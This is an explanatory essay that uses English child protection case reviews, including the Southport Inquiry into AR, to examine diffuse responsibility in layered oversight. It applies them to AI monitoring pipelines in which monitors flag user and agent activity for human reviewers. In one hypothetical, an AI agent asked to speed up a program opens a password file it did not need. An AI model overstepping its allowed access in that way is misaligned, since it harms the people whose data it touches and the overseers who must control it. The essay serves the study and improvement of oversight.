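# What child protection case reviews reveal about diffuse responsibility in layered oversight

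## How child protection and AI monitoring are layered

In layered oversight, several people, bodies or programs check for the same risk, one after another or side by side. Child protection in England has long worked this way. Teachers, doctors, police officers and social workers all look for signs that a child is in danger, and each can share concerns with the others. When a child known to several agencies dies or is seriously harmed, a case review (a published study of how the agencies handled the case) often finds that many people each knew some of the warning signs, but nobody acted on the full set.

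Companies that run AI systems have built a similar arrangement. Programs scan the activity of AI systems and their users, flag some of it, and send the flags to staff who decide what to do. These pipelines are new and outsiders know little about how they fail, whereas English child protection reviews go back decades and trace failures step by step. Whether the same failures would recur in an AI pipeline depends on how closely the two systems resemble each other, which is easiest to see by following one case through each.

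### A concern about a child

Suppose a primary school teacher sees bruises on a seven-year-old's arms twice in a month, and notices the girl goes quiet when anyone mentions her stepfather. The school makes a referral, a formal report of a concern to another body that may act on it. A family doctor or police officer could do the same, and a relative could ring the council directly.

In most of England the referral arrives at a multi-agency safeguarding hub, or MASH, the local team that receives and sorts concerns about children. Some areas call it an "Integrated Front Door" or a "Single Point of Access", according to *MASH implications for policy and practice* (2025) from Foundations, a research centre for children's and family services. Foundations' *Multi-Agency Safeguarding Hubs*, a study by researchers from University College London and Newcastle University, found that some hubs only assess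 how much danger a child is in, while others also work out what the family needs and plan early support. Under the London Borough of Havering's *MASH protocols* (2023), staff from the council, police, probation, health and housing services share one office but remain employed by their own agencies, so they work together without a single chain of command.

Hub staff ask the agencies what they know about the family. The *MASH and referral assessment flow chart* (2024), from one English area, allows four hours for these checks in red cases and 24 hours in amber cases. Staff then compare what they have learned with a threshold, the level of concern at which a layer acts or passes a case on. Much of the detail is set locally. Under Portsmouth MASH's *MASH operating procedures 2025* (2025), for example, locally agreed criteria determine whether a family gets statutory services from social workers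 or an offer of lighter support.

National rules set the pace. The Department for Education's statutory guidance, *Working together to safeguard children 2023* (2023), gives a qualified social work manager or supervisor one working day to choose the next step. The council's social care department should also tell whoever made the referral what it has decided, even if the decision is to do nothing more. For the girl with the bruises there are four possible outcomes, which the CSA Centre's *Children's social care / MASH receive the referral and decide next steps* lists for referrals about sexual abuse and which apply more widely:

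- Social care takes no further action, and closes the case.
- The family gets an offer of early help, such as parenting support or help with housing or mental health. Early help is voluntary. If the parents refuse it, staff should ask why and consider how else to meet the child's needs.
- Social workers begin an assessment under section 17 of the Children Act 1989, which covers children "in need". They have up to 45 working days from the referral, and the services that follow also depend on the family's consent.
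- Social care calls a strategy discussion, the meeting that the guidance requires when there is reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, whether present or likely.

A strategy discussion includes at least a social worker, a health practitioner and a police representative, and the girl's school may join them. Everyone present should be senior enough to commit their agency. They share what they know and agree how any criminal investigation will run, but the council alone decides whether to open an enquiry under section 47 of the same Act, which is the formal investigation into whether a child needs protection. A social worker always leads the enquiry. If it confirms the suspicion, a child protection conference should follow within 15 working days of the strategy discussion. The conference can put the child on a protection plan, with a named social worker and a first review within three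 months. If the council decides against a conference, other practitioners who still have serious concerns can ask for one. If a child's life is at risk, the police or the council can act at once and hold the strategy discussion afterwards.

So the teacher's observation may pass from the school to a hub worker, a manager, a meeting, an investigating social worker and a conference. Each move from one layer to the next is a hand-off. At several hand-offs, someone can close the case or send it down to a voluntary service. This is often the right decision, because many referrals concern families who need help rather than investigation.

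Parts of this system are changing. *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026) merges targeted early help and section 17 support into a single service, "family help". The Department for Education's consultation paper *Improving help and child protection* (2026) describes a new legal duty to set up multi-agency child protection teams in every area. It gives September 2026 as the start date for a duty to share information and 2027 as the expected date of a further revision of the guidance. The deaths and injuries in the published reviews happened under the older arrangements.

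### A flag in an AI company

In an AI company, the first layer is usually a monitor, a program that scans the activity of users or AI agents and flags some of it. The monitor is often an AI model itself. A human reviewer then examines the flagged activity and decides what happens next.

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, monitors its users. Automated tools look for signs of harmful activity in what users write and do. These tools include AI models that reason about a text, simpler classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and lists of blocked terms. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange together with the conversation around it and any pattern over time. That context could matter if, for example, a man tells the chatbot over several weeks that his former manager ruined his life, and then asks what time the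 office car park empties. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules and have the account closed, or send the case up for a fuller human review.

Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small review team and stated more tentatively that the company "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to law enforcement. At that time, OpenAI did not report users who were a danger only to themselves, for privacy reasons.

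OpenAI's statements about its own procedures allow a comparison of structure, but they are not evidence of how well the procedures work. In England the successive layers mostly belong to different employers with different legal duties. In OpenAI's account, one company controls every step before the police, which ought to make hand-offs easier. But the English manager must decide within one working day and answer the referrer, while OpenAI mentions neither a deadline for its reviewers nor anyone who stays responsible for a case once the police have it.

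An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for instance by writing and running code on a company's computers. A monitor reads the commands the agent runs, the files it opens and, in some systems, its written reasoning. Suppose an agent assigned to speed up a slow program opens a file of passwords it did not need. The monitor flags the step. A reviewer, perhaps an engineer, tries to work out whether opening the file was harmless. A safety specialist or a manager then decides whether to stop the agent, cut its access or search for the same behaviour elsewhere. The final outside body, if there is one, might be a customer whose data the agent touched, an independent evaluator or a regulator.

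A reviewer's options depend on whether the danger comes from a user or an AI agent. A company can close the account of a man with a grudge, but he is still at large, and only someone outside the company can visit him. With an agent, the company or its customer can often remove the danger by switching the agent off. But the reviewer is then judging their own employer's product, and stopping it has a drawback for the employer that banning a user does not.

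### Who is bound to act, and on what

Responsibility is diffuse when many parties could act on a risk but none is clearly required to. If the girl's teacher, her doctor and a police officer who once visited the house have each seen something worrying, any of them could press for an investigation. But unless someone is responsible for combining their observations, each can reasonably think that one of the others should act, even if none of them is lazy or indifferent.

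The opposite of diffuse responsibility is a risk owner, the one person or body responsible for making sure a risk is assessed and dealt with, whoever else is involved. Under the English guidance, for example, when a child from one council's area needs emergency protection in another's, the council where the child is found must act, even if the home council already knows the family. It stays responsible until the home council explicitly accepts the case, with written confirmation, so leaving the home council a telephone message is not enough.

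A threshold can exclude a case for good or bad reasons. For example, a user who describes violent fantasies but shows no sign of intending to act on them may fall below OpenAI's threshold for calling the police and still worry the reviewer. Any threshold produces two kinds of error: misses, where a dangerous case is let through, and false alarms, where a harmless case is flagged. OpenAI reported misses in 2025, when some content escaped its automatic blocks because a classifier underestimated its severity. A monitor might raise a false alarm by mistaking a crime novelist's murder scene for a plan. People can make both errors too. For example, a reviewer who wrongly closes an accurate flag produces a miss.

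Lowering a threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, which can far outnumber real cases when danger is rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 conversations are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless conversations will produce about 1,009 flags, from which human reviewers must pick out the nine that matter. A hub that receives referrals about bruises has a similar problem, though a much higher share of its referrals are real cases.

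### The published reviews

Until the reforms of 2017 to 2019, a child's death from abuse usually led to a serious case review, which a local board of agencies commissioned and published. The Children and Social Work Act 2017 created the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, an independent national body. The Panel's *Guidance for Safeguarding Partners* (2025) sets out the process that replaced serious case reviews. When a council knows or suspects abuse or neglect and the child dies or suffers serious harm, it must notify the Panel within five working days of learning of the incident. The council, the police and the local health body then have 15 working days to complete a rapid review. Afterwards, they consider whether to carry out a local child safeguarding practice review, a longer study of how the agencies worked together.

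The Panel itself can commission a national review when a case is complex or of national importance. Some national reviews cover one or two cases, and others cover a theme. A recent one in Safeguarding Warwickshire's *National Panel Reports* is about the safety of unborn babies and infants. All of these reviews are meant to prevent a recurrence, and they mostly record how the agencies behaved towards a child victim.

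A statutory inquiry is rarer and larger. A minister sets it up under the Inquiries Act 2005, and its chair can compel witnesses to give evidence. The most recent to deal at length with divided responsibility for a child is the Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford. It covers the attack of 29 July 2024, in which a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance and yoga class. Fulford refers to the attacker only as "the perpetrator" or AR, to spare the young survivors. His first report appeared in April 2026. Shabana Mahmood (2026), the Home Secretary, expects a second in spring 2027, on people fixated on extreme violence.

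Case reviews usually concern a child in danger, whereas AR was a danger to others. The case is still relevant because warnings about him followed the same routes as reports of the bruises in the example above, from schools and police to the hub, social care and early help. It is also relevant because Fulford examined directly who owned the risk, and he concluded that nobody did. The case resembles AI monitoring more closely than the others do in that the person the agencies were watching was also the source of the danger, as a violent user or a misbehaving agent would be. It is less typical in that the English procedures exist mainly to protect the child, and none of them was well suited to a threat from the child to other people.

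### Patterns that recur

The reviews describe very different families, but their accounts of the agencies have much in common. A government policy statement, *Multi-agency child protection teams*, cites two national reports from 2022, one of them on the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson. Both found that poor information sharing, poor joint decisions and a lack of coordinated action are key factors when protection fails. Three more specific patterns underlie these findings.

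Often each agency assumed that another had acted. This is an easy assumption to make after a referral, because sending one feels like acting. To prevent one form of this error, the national guidance sets a standard that practitioners should never assume a colleague or relative has already passed information on.

The agencies also applied different thresholds. A police officer asks whether there is evidence of a crime, a hub worker whether significant harm is likely, and a mental health service whether the child has a condition it can treat. A child can fall just short of all these tests and still be in great danger, and each agency's refusal will look correct by its own test.

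Records are also split between agencies. The school knows about the absences, the GP surgery about the injuries and the police about the calls to the address, and the danger is visible only to someone who sees all three. According to Havering's protocols, serious case reviews have consistently cited weak information sharing as a factor. The hubs exist mainly to improve it.

The reviews also show a fourth pattern, which gets less attention, in which one layer relies on another's all-clear. When social care closes the file on the girl with the bruises, her teacher, who still sees her every day, may conclude that experts have looked into the family and found it safe, and so worry less about the next bruise. But social care may have closed the file only because the evidence fell short of a threshold or the parents declined an offer of help.

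## What a case review can and cannot prove

These four patterns come from cases that ended badly, because those are the only cases agencies have to review. How much the patterns can show about AI monitoring depends on how reviewers gather their evidence and how far the causes of failure can be identified from failures alone.

### How reviewers work

In a rapid review, the local partners establish the basic facts, check whether any child still needs immediate protection, and decide whether they would learn more from a longer local review. According to the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Annual Report 2023 to 2024* (2024), they should finish and publish that longer review within six months of the rapid review.

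An independent reviewer often writes the case review. *Why doesn't anything change?* (Ball, 2026) describes the process in Swindon, a town in south-west England where the local safeguarding partnership received three notifications of serious neglect between May and August 2025. Each agency that had dealt with the children wrote a report on its own involvement. These agencies included the police, a hospital, schools, GP practices, the probation service and the council's housing service. Practitioners then met in a workshop for each case, and senior managers held another in March 2026. Ball wrote a separate review of each case, then a thematic report that also covered three earlier Swindon reviews by other authors.

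Reviewers get most of their evidence from the agencies under review, and that evidence is limited to the records that survive. When Swindon's community health service moved to a new computer system, supervision notes, visit records and details of clinic contacts were not transferred. The service admitted that it could no longer give a complete account of what its staff had done.

Reviewers do not set out to decide who was at fault. Southwark Safeguarding Children Partnership, in London, states that reviews do not exist to hold individuals or agencies to account. However, Research in Practice's *Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Learning Support and Capability Project* (2025), a study that the Panel commissioned on how local partnerships learn from reviews, found that some practitioners associated the process with blame and worried about the professional consequences. These worries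 give a social worker a reason to be guarded about the decision the reviewer most needs to understand.

### How many cases there are

The Department for Education's *Serious incident notifications* records 357 notifications for the year to 31 March 2026. Of these, 160 concerned a child's death and 188 serious harm. The other nine were mostly incidents in which the perpetrator was a child who had probably also suffered abuse or neglect. Councils must also report the death of any child in their care, whatever the cause. They reported 34 of the 160 deaths only because of this rule, with no sign of abuse or neglect, which leaves 126 other deaths.

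The total was 19 higher than a year earlier, but far below the peak of 536 in 2021. The fall since 2021 does not show that children have become safer, because the department knows that councils fail to report some incidents that meet the definition. It considers the figures too incomplete for "meaningful analysis" and proposes to stop publishing them.

The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel counted 330 rapid reviews of incidents in 2023 to 2024, including only those where abuse or neglect was known or suspected. It also considered 82 local reviews that year, some of them about incidents from as far back as 2021. The Panel's *parental mental health and pre school children* reports that the year's incidents affected 485 children, which is more than the number of rapid reviews because one incident can involve several siblings. Its *Q4 rapid review analysis* recorded 60 rapid reviews for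 January to March 2026. Half of them followed a death, and nearly half of the children were under one.

Only some of these incidents lead to a published review, and the selection is uneven. London SCB's *London Rapid Reviews Analysis Report 1* (2025) looked at 79 rapid reviews by London's local partnerships. The number per partnership ranged from none to nine, with no clear link to population or other safeguarding figures. London SCB took this as a sign that areas apply the notification threshold differently. Only 38% of the rapid reviews recommended a longer local or national review. Rapid reviews are not published, so the public learns mainly about the minority of incidents that local partners judged worth a longer review.

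### What the pooled reviews find

A single review describes one family and one set of agencies. To look for wider patterns, university teams led by Peter Sidebotham (2016), Marian Brandon (2020) and Jonathan Dickens (2022) pooled the old serious case reviews, each drawing on a few hundred cases. All three analyses identified weak information sharing.

The Panel now does similar work each year. Its report for 2023 to 2024 examined cases of pre-school children whose parents had mental health needs. These reviews showed poor communication within and between services, especially between those that treat adults and those that look after children. Practitioners tended to concentrate on what they could see, such as the state of the home, and to overlook a parent's deteriorating mental health. In October 2026 the Panel published ten "persistent themes" from its reviews. Safeguarding Network's *Persistent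 safeguarding themes from the CSPR panel* lists "information sharing and triangulation" as one of them. Triangulation means comparing information about a child from different sources, such as nursery attendance records and police call-outs.

A list of themes doesn't show how often each one occurred. Even exact percentages wouldn't show whether a theme made harm more likely, because every case reviewed ended in death or serious harm.

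### The missing comparison group

Children's social care already knew the family in almost nine out of ten incidents in 2023 to 2024. Social workers deal with families in difficulty, and they would know most such families whether or not a child later came to harm, so this figure is not evidence that their visits endanger children. To learn the effect of their involvement, researchers would also have to look at similar families whose children stayed safe.

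Suppose reviewers find poor information sharing in 80% of fatal cases, and it also occurs in 60% of comparable cases that ended safely. Learning that agencies shared information badly would then multiply the odds of a death by only 1.33 (80/60), relative to the odds for such families in general.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 families with similar problems, ten lose a child. Agencies shared information badly in eight of those ten cases and in 5,994 of the other 9,990. About one in 750 families lost a child where agencies shared badly, compared with about one in 2,000 where they shared well. Poor sharing is therefore associated with odds of death 2.67 times as high, which would be a good reason to improve it. But 5,994 of the 6,002 families with poor sharing did not lose a child, so anyone who treated poor sharing as a sign of imminent death would nearly always be wrong.

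Published reviews might show that information sharing was poor in 80% of fatal cases. If poor sharing were just as common in safe cases, the odds of a death would be the same with poor sharing as with good. If it occurred in only 20% of safe cases, the odds would be 16 times higher with poor sharing. Reviews of fatal cases alone cannot show which is true, because they don't include the rate in safe cases.

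A comparison group would not by itself show whether poor information sharing contributes to children's deaths. A family that moves every few months may be both more dangerous for a child and harder for agencies to track. Poor sharing would then be correlated with deaths even if better sharing would have saved no one. Researchers would need to compare families who moved equally often and had similar other problems.

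### How hindsight changes the evidence

A reviewer knows how the case ended, so some details in the file look far more significant than they did at the time. The fullest argument about this concerns Lord Laming's 2003 report on the murder of Victoria Climbié, a girl known to several London councils. Laming believed that social workers should have recognised from the beginning that she was at risk. Sinclair and Corden disagreed in *A management solution to keeping children safe* (2005), written for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that funds social research.

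Sinclair and Corden find the early warning signs on Laming's list "hardly conclusive". Victoria did not look much like her passport photograph, but French and British officials had accepted the woman with her as her mother. She was not at school, but the family were in temporary housing and expected to move. The cut on her face had an explanation. All this also fitted a well-meaning immigrant struggling to house and feed a child, and most professionals understood it that way. Months later, Victoria's records mentioned neglect, emotional abuse and a suspicion of some physical abuse. Sinclair and Corden point out that many children fit that description and that "hardly any of them die within a few months of the description".

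Knowledge of the outcome may also have affected judgements about a whole organisation. Not long before Victoria's death, the government's Social Services Inspectorate took part in a very positive review of social services in Haringey, the council Laming criticised most. Soon after her death, the Inspectorate produced a much more critical review. Hindsight may not be the only reason for the change, since the later review focused on childcare practice and Laming found some negative points in the text of the earlier one. But the change suggests that a badly run department is easier to recognise after a child has died.

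Sinclair and Corden also argue that social services have to take risks because they cannot investigate everyone. In research from the 1990s, only 15% of child abuse referrals reached a child protection conference. Staff close or set aside the rest, and in most cases nothing terrible follows. Sinclair and Corden compare treating every family like Victoria's as an emergency to detaining everyone with flu symptoms in case they have SARS. Investigations would multiply, parents would hesitate to ask for help, and more children would go into care at a time when many areas were short of foster carers. Agencies have to trade misses against false alarms, but a case review describes the miss in detail and has no record of the false alarms they avoided.

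Sinclair and Corden's paper is based mainly on Laming's account, and they admit that their kinder reading of the family's early months in England is speculation. They do not defend the standard of practice, and they agree that some senior doctors made serious mistakes and that Haringey's lack of urgency mattered. Their case is most convincing for the early contacts, when social workers had little information.

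If several people each made a reasonable judgement based on the part of the case they knew, and the child still died, that excuses them more than it excuses the arrangement they worked in. The next question is why nobody was in a position to know more.

### What a single case can establish

A reviewer does not always need a comparison group. Suppose the police had recorded a violent incident at the home of the girl with bruises on her arms the week before, the hub never asked them, and the manager closed the case for lack of evidence. Suppose also that the local criteria call for a strategy discussion whenever a child has unexplained bruises and there has been recent violence at home. A reviewer can then use the dated records and written criteria to show that the missing police record would have changed the manager's decision, or at least should have.

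The best reply to the objections is that a careful review can show, step by step, that a failure mechanism operated in a real agency with trained staff. One documented case can also refute a general assurance, such as a council's claim that a child seen by five agencies cannot be missed. The reply is strongest when the reviewer relies on what each person knew on each date, since this is also the main protection against hindsight.

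The reviewer can show that the hub would have called a strategy discussion, but can only guess whether the discussion would have saved the girl. The reviewer also can't tell how often hubs fail to ask the police and no harm follows. To find that out, researchers have to start with all referrals, or a random sample of them, and follow them forward whatever the outcome. The 15% figure came from research on referrals in general, so it can describe how the system ordinarily works, which no number of case reviews could do.

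### Why the same findings return

In Swindon, the eldest of a large group of neglected siblings told professionals that social workers had been involved "loads of times" and that nothing had ever changed. The child's question, which became the title of Ball's report, could also be asked of the reviews. Swindon has had six reviews on neglect since December 2022, and Ball found the same themes running through them: unclear thresholds, weak supervision, little use of family history, and staff who disagreed with a decision but did not formally challenge it. Ball wrote three of the six, and these give some of the same advice in almost identical words. That is partly because they share an author, but the themes also appear in the three earlier reviews, which had three different authors.

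Ball attributes much of the repetition to conditions that no front-line worker controlled. Ofsted, the inspectorate for schools and children's services, rated the council's children's social care "good" in 2019 and "inadequate" in 2023. Between those ratings, the council went through the pandemic, changes of leadership and unfilled posts. Managers introduced training, but the staff they trained then left. Those who stayed often missed later courses and blamed their workload. In January 2024 the council launched new early intervention teams, which at first had no guidance and no IT system of their own. The strategy behind these teams did not list neglect among its priorities. Inspectors have since reported progress but still found some children waiting too long in harmful homes.

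Research in Practice found a similar mismatch between problems and remedies elsewhere. Its researchers interviewed reviewers, families and members of local partnerships, and held focus groups with health and police staff. The sample was small, so the study is a better guide to how reviews go wrong than to how often they do. Action plans tended to address what had happened and neglect why. The lessons were nearly always to provide more training, update tools or revise procedures. One participant from the health service objected that staff had the knowledge but struggled to apply it, given the culture, leadership and resources around them.

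A reviewer who traces a failure to funding or staffing has little incentive to say so. Partnerships prefer specific, measurable recommendations, which are easier to write about a social worker's assessments than about a shortage of social workers. Some partnerships and reviewers also doubted the value of national recommendations because they saw little sign that anyone at national level acted on them.

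Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, had recommended a different method in her 2011 review of child protection for the government. Research in Practice quotes her case for a "systems approach" like the one the NHS had adopted for patient safety. Reviewers using this approach try to understand why professionals acted as they did, so that any changes fit the conditions they work in. Munro wanted to stop responding to each failure with more prescriptive rules, and she expected the change to require a "radical reconceptualisation of the task". Fourteen years later, Research in Practice concluded that a radical shift was still necessary.

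The same findings would also recur for a statistical reason, even if every partnership learned well. If poor sharing does cause the extra deaths among the 10,000 families, and agencies halved the number of families affected by it, deaths would fall from ten to seven or eight. Poor sharing would still appear in just over half of the fatal cases, and reviewers would go on reporting it. The two or three children who lived would not feature in any review. So a recurring finding does not prove that earlier reforms failed. The evidence of failure is firmer in Swindon, because Ball can show how the lessons were lost.

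### What follows for AI monitoring

Child protection reviews contain no evidence about AI systems, so applying their findings to one means reasoning by analogy. The analogy is reasonable when the conditions that produced the failure also exist in the AI pipeline. For example, a reviewer of flagged conversations who cannot see a user's earlier flags is in much the same position as a social worker who cannot see a family's history, and might well make the same mistake. A company can use the case reviews to decide where to look for a failure, but only an incident or an experiment can show whether it actually occurs there.

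Nobody can estimate from English case reviews what share of dangerous users or agents a company misses because of poor hand-offs, or how much fixing those hand-offs would help. Public accounts of AI incidents do not fill this gap because they have the same bias. Incidents usually become public after something has visibly gone wrong, so the flags that reviewers handled badly without consequence remain unknown.

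An AI company could collect the evidence missing from case reviews much more easily than a council could. It could draw a random sample of flags its reviewers dismissed and conversations its monitor never flagged, and have other staff examine them without knowing the original decision. It could also plant the same invented case in two versions of its pipeline, only one of which names a risk owner, and compare what happens. A council cannot experiment with a child in danger, so it has to learn mostly from cases where it has already failed a child.

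## When passing a case on is treated as dealing with it

Senior witnesses at the Southport Inquiry gave no consistent answer when asked which agency had been responsible for the danger AR posed to other people. Only the council's youth justice service accepted a share of the responsibility, and only for assessing the risk during the eleven months AR spent under a court order.

Fulford, the inquiry's chair, called the agencies' failure to take responsibility for the risk the most important conclusion of his first report. From October 2019, agencies noticed the danger many times, then referred AR to someone else or closed his case and treated that as managing the risk. Any one agency would find this mistake hard to see, because its file ends with a completed action such as a referral to the hub.

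### Six months of referrals

In early October 2019, AR, then 13, repeatedly told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil he believed had bullied him. Childline told the National Crime Agency, which told Lancashire Constabulary. Two constables visited AR at home on the evening of 7 October. He said he had taken a knife to Range High School about ten times and would have used it if things with the other boy had reached a certain point. The constables alerted the school and made a high-risk referral to the MASH at Lancashire County Council.

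The warning had moved quickly until hub staff decided that the council's early help service could manage the case. At the Southport Inquiry (2025), counsel suggested to a witness that the case had reached the hub as high risk. The witness replied that this was the police's own definition. According to Lancashire Constabulary's closing statement (2025), early help did not try to contact the family until 29 October. A support worker visited on 6 November but could not see AR.

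The knife also needed a criminal investigation, but Range High School is in the area of a different force, Merseyside Police. One of the Lancashire constables asked Merseyside whether the school had reported the knife and learned it had not. Lancashire closed its file on 9 December with no Merseyside crime number on it.

Range High School expelled AR and referred him to the local child and adolescent mental health service (CAMHS). CAMHS closed the case after two days because the referral described a risk of crime but no mental health problem, and suggested a council youth team instead. AR moved to The Acorns School, a unit for pupils who cannot attend mainstream schools. On his first day, the deputy head, Joanne Hodson, asked why he had taken a knife to Range, and he answered, "to use it".

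Over the next seven weeks AR looked up American school shootings in class and asked for a picture of a severed head. The Acorns School tried another branch of CAMHS, which declined because AR's GP was in the wrong borough. On 4 December staff warned one of the constables that AR could "fall through the cracks" and that a serious incident was possible. The next day they referred him to Prevent, the government programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism.

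Six days later AR took a taxi to Range High School with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife. He could not reach the boy he wanted to kill, so he attacked another pupil with the stick. Merseyside Police arrested him. Fulford considers that this attack left no doubt about the danger AR posed.

Social care held strategy meetings on 17 December and 6 January with Prevent, CAMHS, Merseyside Police and both schools. Such meetings are held to decide whether a child is at risk of significant harm, and those present concluded that neither AR nor his brother was. Lancashire's community safety officers came to the first meeting, but a social worker then told them their agency had no further role. They already believed Prevent was leading, because the school had made a referral to it.

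On 21 January 2020 the forensic mental health service, which specialises in young people who may be dangerous, hosted another meeting. CAMHS did not attend. The participants discussed who should assess AR's risk, and someone suggested that The Acorns School had been left "holding the baby". They did not settle on a lead agency.

Prevent closed its case ten days later. The officer found no terrorism concern but described AR as extremely vulnerable and in need of support from the other agencies already involved. Within 38 days of Prevent relying on them, four of those agencies had closed his case or reduced their involvement. On 4 March social care stepped his case down to early help, two weeks after classing him as a child in need. On 8 March the health team that had assessed him in police custody closed his case. The forensic service did the same on 9 March. It had not carried out a structured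 risk assessment because it wanted an autism diagnosis first. CAMHS had also closed its case by then.

AR received the autism diagnosis at the end of 2020. A health witness accepted that early 2021 would have been a good time to refer him back to the forensic service, but the inquiry's chronology contains no such referral.

### The school that kept raising concerns

The youth justice service supervised AR for most of 2020. It first assessed his risk of serious harm as medium, largely because he had no immediate opportunity to hurt anyone. The assessor does not seem to have known that AR had twice said he meant to use the knives he carried. The service lowered the risk to low in December 2020 and closed the case a month later when the court order ended.

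Early help closed AR's case four times, in June 2020, January 2021, March 2022 and September 2023. The first time was because of pandemic restrictions, and the last was because AR would not see anyone and his parents did not want more parenting support. Fulford judged that the service repeatedly closed the case although its work had achieved little or nothing. Because early help is voluntary, a family's refusal gives the service a reason to close the case, even when the refusal is a bad sign.

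The Acorns School objected at several of these points. In May 2020 Hodson wrote to the early help and youth justice workers that AR's father still saw his son as the victim of the December attack, and that the risk to her staff and pupils had grown. The early help worker replied that the father's opinion did not affect the risk and that Hodson had provided no new information. The youth justice worker gave a similar answer and cited her own medium rating. The school then argued unsuccessfully against the June closure.

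AR's school referred him to Prevent again in February 2021, after seeing Instagram posts in which he praised Colonel Gaddafi's regime, and in April, after he looked up a London bombing in class. Officers closed both referrals within three weeks. They relied on the referral forms and sought no further information, according to the Home Office's review of his case, *Prevent learning review* (2025).

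The school made mistakes as well. It had a record of AR's internet searches on 15 November 2019, including repeated searches for images of severe injuries, but the police did not see it until after the Southport attack. In January 2022 staff recorded AR saying that violence was sometimes necessary. They discussed telling Prevent but decided not to. By then Prevent had closed three referrals from the school, which may have discouraged staff from making a fourth.

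Hodson and her colleagues did more than anyone else to connect AR's violence with his interest in atrocities. They could refer him, object and refuse to have him in the building, but they had no power to make another agency assess him.

### A knife on a bus

On 17 March 2022, AR, now 15, was due to visit his next school, Presfield High. He went missing instead, and Lancashire police officers found him on a bus with a small kitchen knife, which he handed over. On the drive home he told them he had wanted to stab someone so that the police would arrest him and his social media accounts would disappear. He also mentioned poison. The officers took him home to his parents. The police opened a criminal investigation and quickly closed it, attributing his behaviour to his mental health.

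The incident is the best test of the whole arrangement because AR had done something that could have led to his arrest and the records show what each agency already knew.

| Agency | What it knew before 17 March 2022 |
|---|---|
| Lancashire Constabulary | In 2019 AR admitted taking a knife to school and said he would have used it. His parents had called 999 about him twice in November 2021. |
| Merseyside Police | AR attacked a pupil in December 2019 with a knife in his backpack. |
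| Counter Terrorism Policing | The Acorns School had referred him to Prevent three times. |
| The Acorns School | He had searched for school shootings and talked about murder and violence for over two years. |
| Early help | He had assaulted his father, held worrying political views and would not say how he earned money online. |
| CAMHS | He was autistic and anxious, had stopped going out for long periods, and had threatened his father. |

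No agency knew that AR had bought castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, in January 2022, or that he had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual the previous summer.

The two officers on the bus were probationary constables who knew very little of this. Lancashire Constabulary admits that one of them confused the events of October and December 2019. Other officers in the force had learned of the first Prevent referral at the time but had not recorded it, so the constables could not find it. They decided not to arrest AR because he was a compliant child with mental health problems and because they thought other agencies were better placed to deal with him, although early help had closed his case three days earlier.

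The follow-up was no better. One of the constables made a high-risk referral to the hub, where staff tried to reach AR's mother, got no answer and closed the case. A council worker interviewed AR about going missing but had little information, and he denied having had a weapon. His CAMHS nurse saw him the day after the incident, heard nothing about a knife and recorded no change in his risk. His psychiatrist later learned about the knife, but not about the poison or the threat to stab someone, and did not ask him about the knife.

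Fulford concludes that if the agencies had understood AR's history even moderately well, the police would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have found the castor beans and the manual. Lancashire Constabulary argues that an arrest for the knife alone would probably not have led to a search, but it accepts that the constables should have called a supervisor when AR mentioned poison, and that doing so might have led to a search. In *Statement from Chief Constable Sacha Hatchett*, the chief constable accepts that the force had an opportunity to arrest AR and did not adequately assess his risk to others.

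The constabulary also argues that a timid boy with a small knife rarely turns out to have ricin ingredients at home. This is a fair defence of two inexperienced officers, who hear many empty threats and cannot search a house after each one. It defends the system around them less well, because the argument applies only to someone who doesn't know the boy's history, and several agencies knew it. He had a conviction for attacking a pupil, a recorded intention to kill and three Prevent referrals, which few boys with a knife on a bus have.

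The dated records show that the officers lacked information that should have changed their decision. The judgement that a search would have prevented the attack 28 months later is less certain but reasonable, since the force itself thinks a court would probably have imprisoned AR for what a search would have found.

### The last two years

The case kept moving between agencies after the bus incident. In May 2022 AR tried to flood the house, and the police made another high-risk referral to the hub. The parents told the officers they would contact CAMHS and their GP, but contacted neither. When Presfield High School asked the hub for AR's history two days later, the council refused to share it without a parent's consent or an immediate safeguarding risk.

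By March 2023 the school had not seen AR for ten months. On 20 March it asked Sefton Council to visit. AR's mother refused to let the council's officer in, and Sefton suggested contacting the police. On 21 March Lancashire Constabulary declined to visit, under a policy of leaving welfare checks to other services when there is no immediate danger. On 22 March the hub said the case did not meet its threshold for a child protection investigation. Cheryl Smith, the school's safeguarding lead, had read an earlier risk assessment of AR. She told the inquiry she thought "Lancashire Council" was responsible for managing the danger, but its children's services had not had an open case on him for a year.

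AR's father asked for help two weeks later, and early help reopened the case and kept it open until September 2023. In February 2024 a CAMHS worker entered "none" on a form for the risks AR posed to others. AR had bought three machetes over the previous year. CAMHS closed his case on 23 July 2024, six days before the attack.

The parents knew much more than the agencies by then. On 22 July AR's father had stopped him from taking a taxi to Range High School, and believed AR had a knife in his bag. Fulford found that the attack would not have happened if the parents had reported what they knew. He separately found that it would very probably not have happened if a suitable system with reasonable resources had dealt with AR's risk from December 2019.

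### Why no agency had to keep the case

Three structural problems made each refusal or closure easy to justify.

AR's intention to hurt other people could come up under three frameworks, but dealing with it was not the main purpose of any of them. Prevent is meant to stop people being drawn into terrorism, and AR had no clear ideology. Child protection is meant to stop harm to the child, and social workers found no sign that AR's parents neglected him. Early help tries to improve parenting and family life before a case becomes serious. The national arrangements for managing dangerous offenders were also of little use, because they mainly cover people with more serious convictions and rarely include children.

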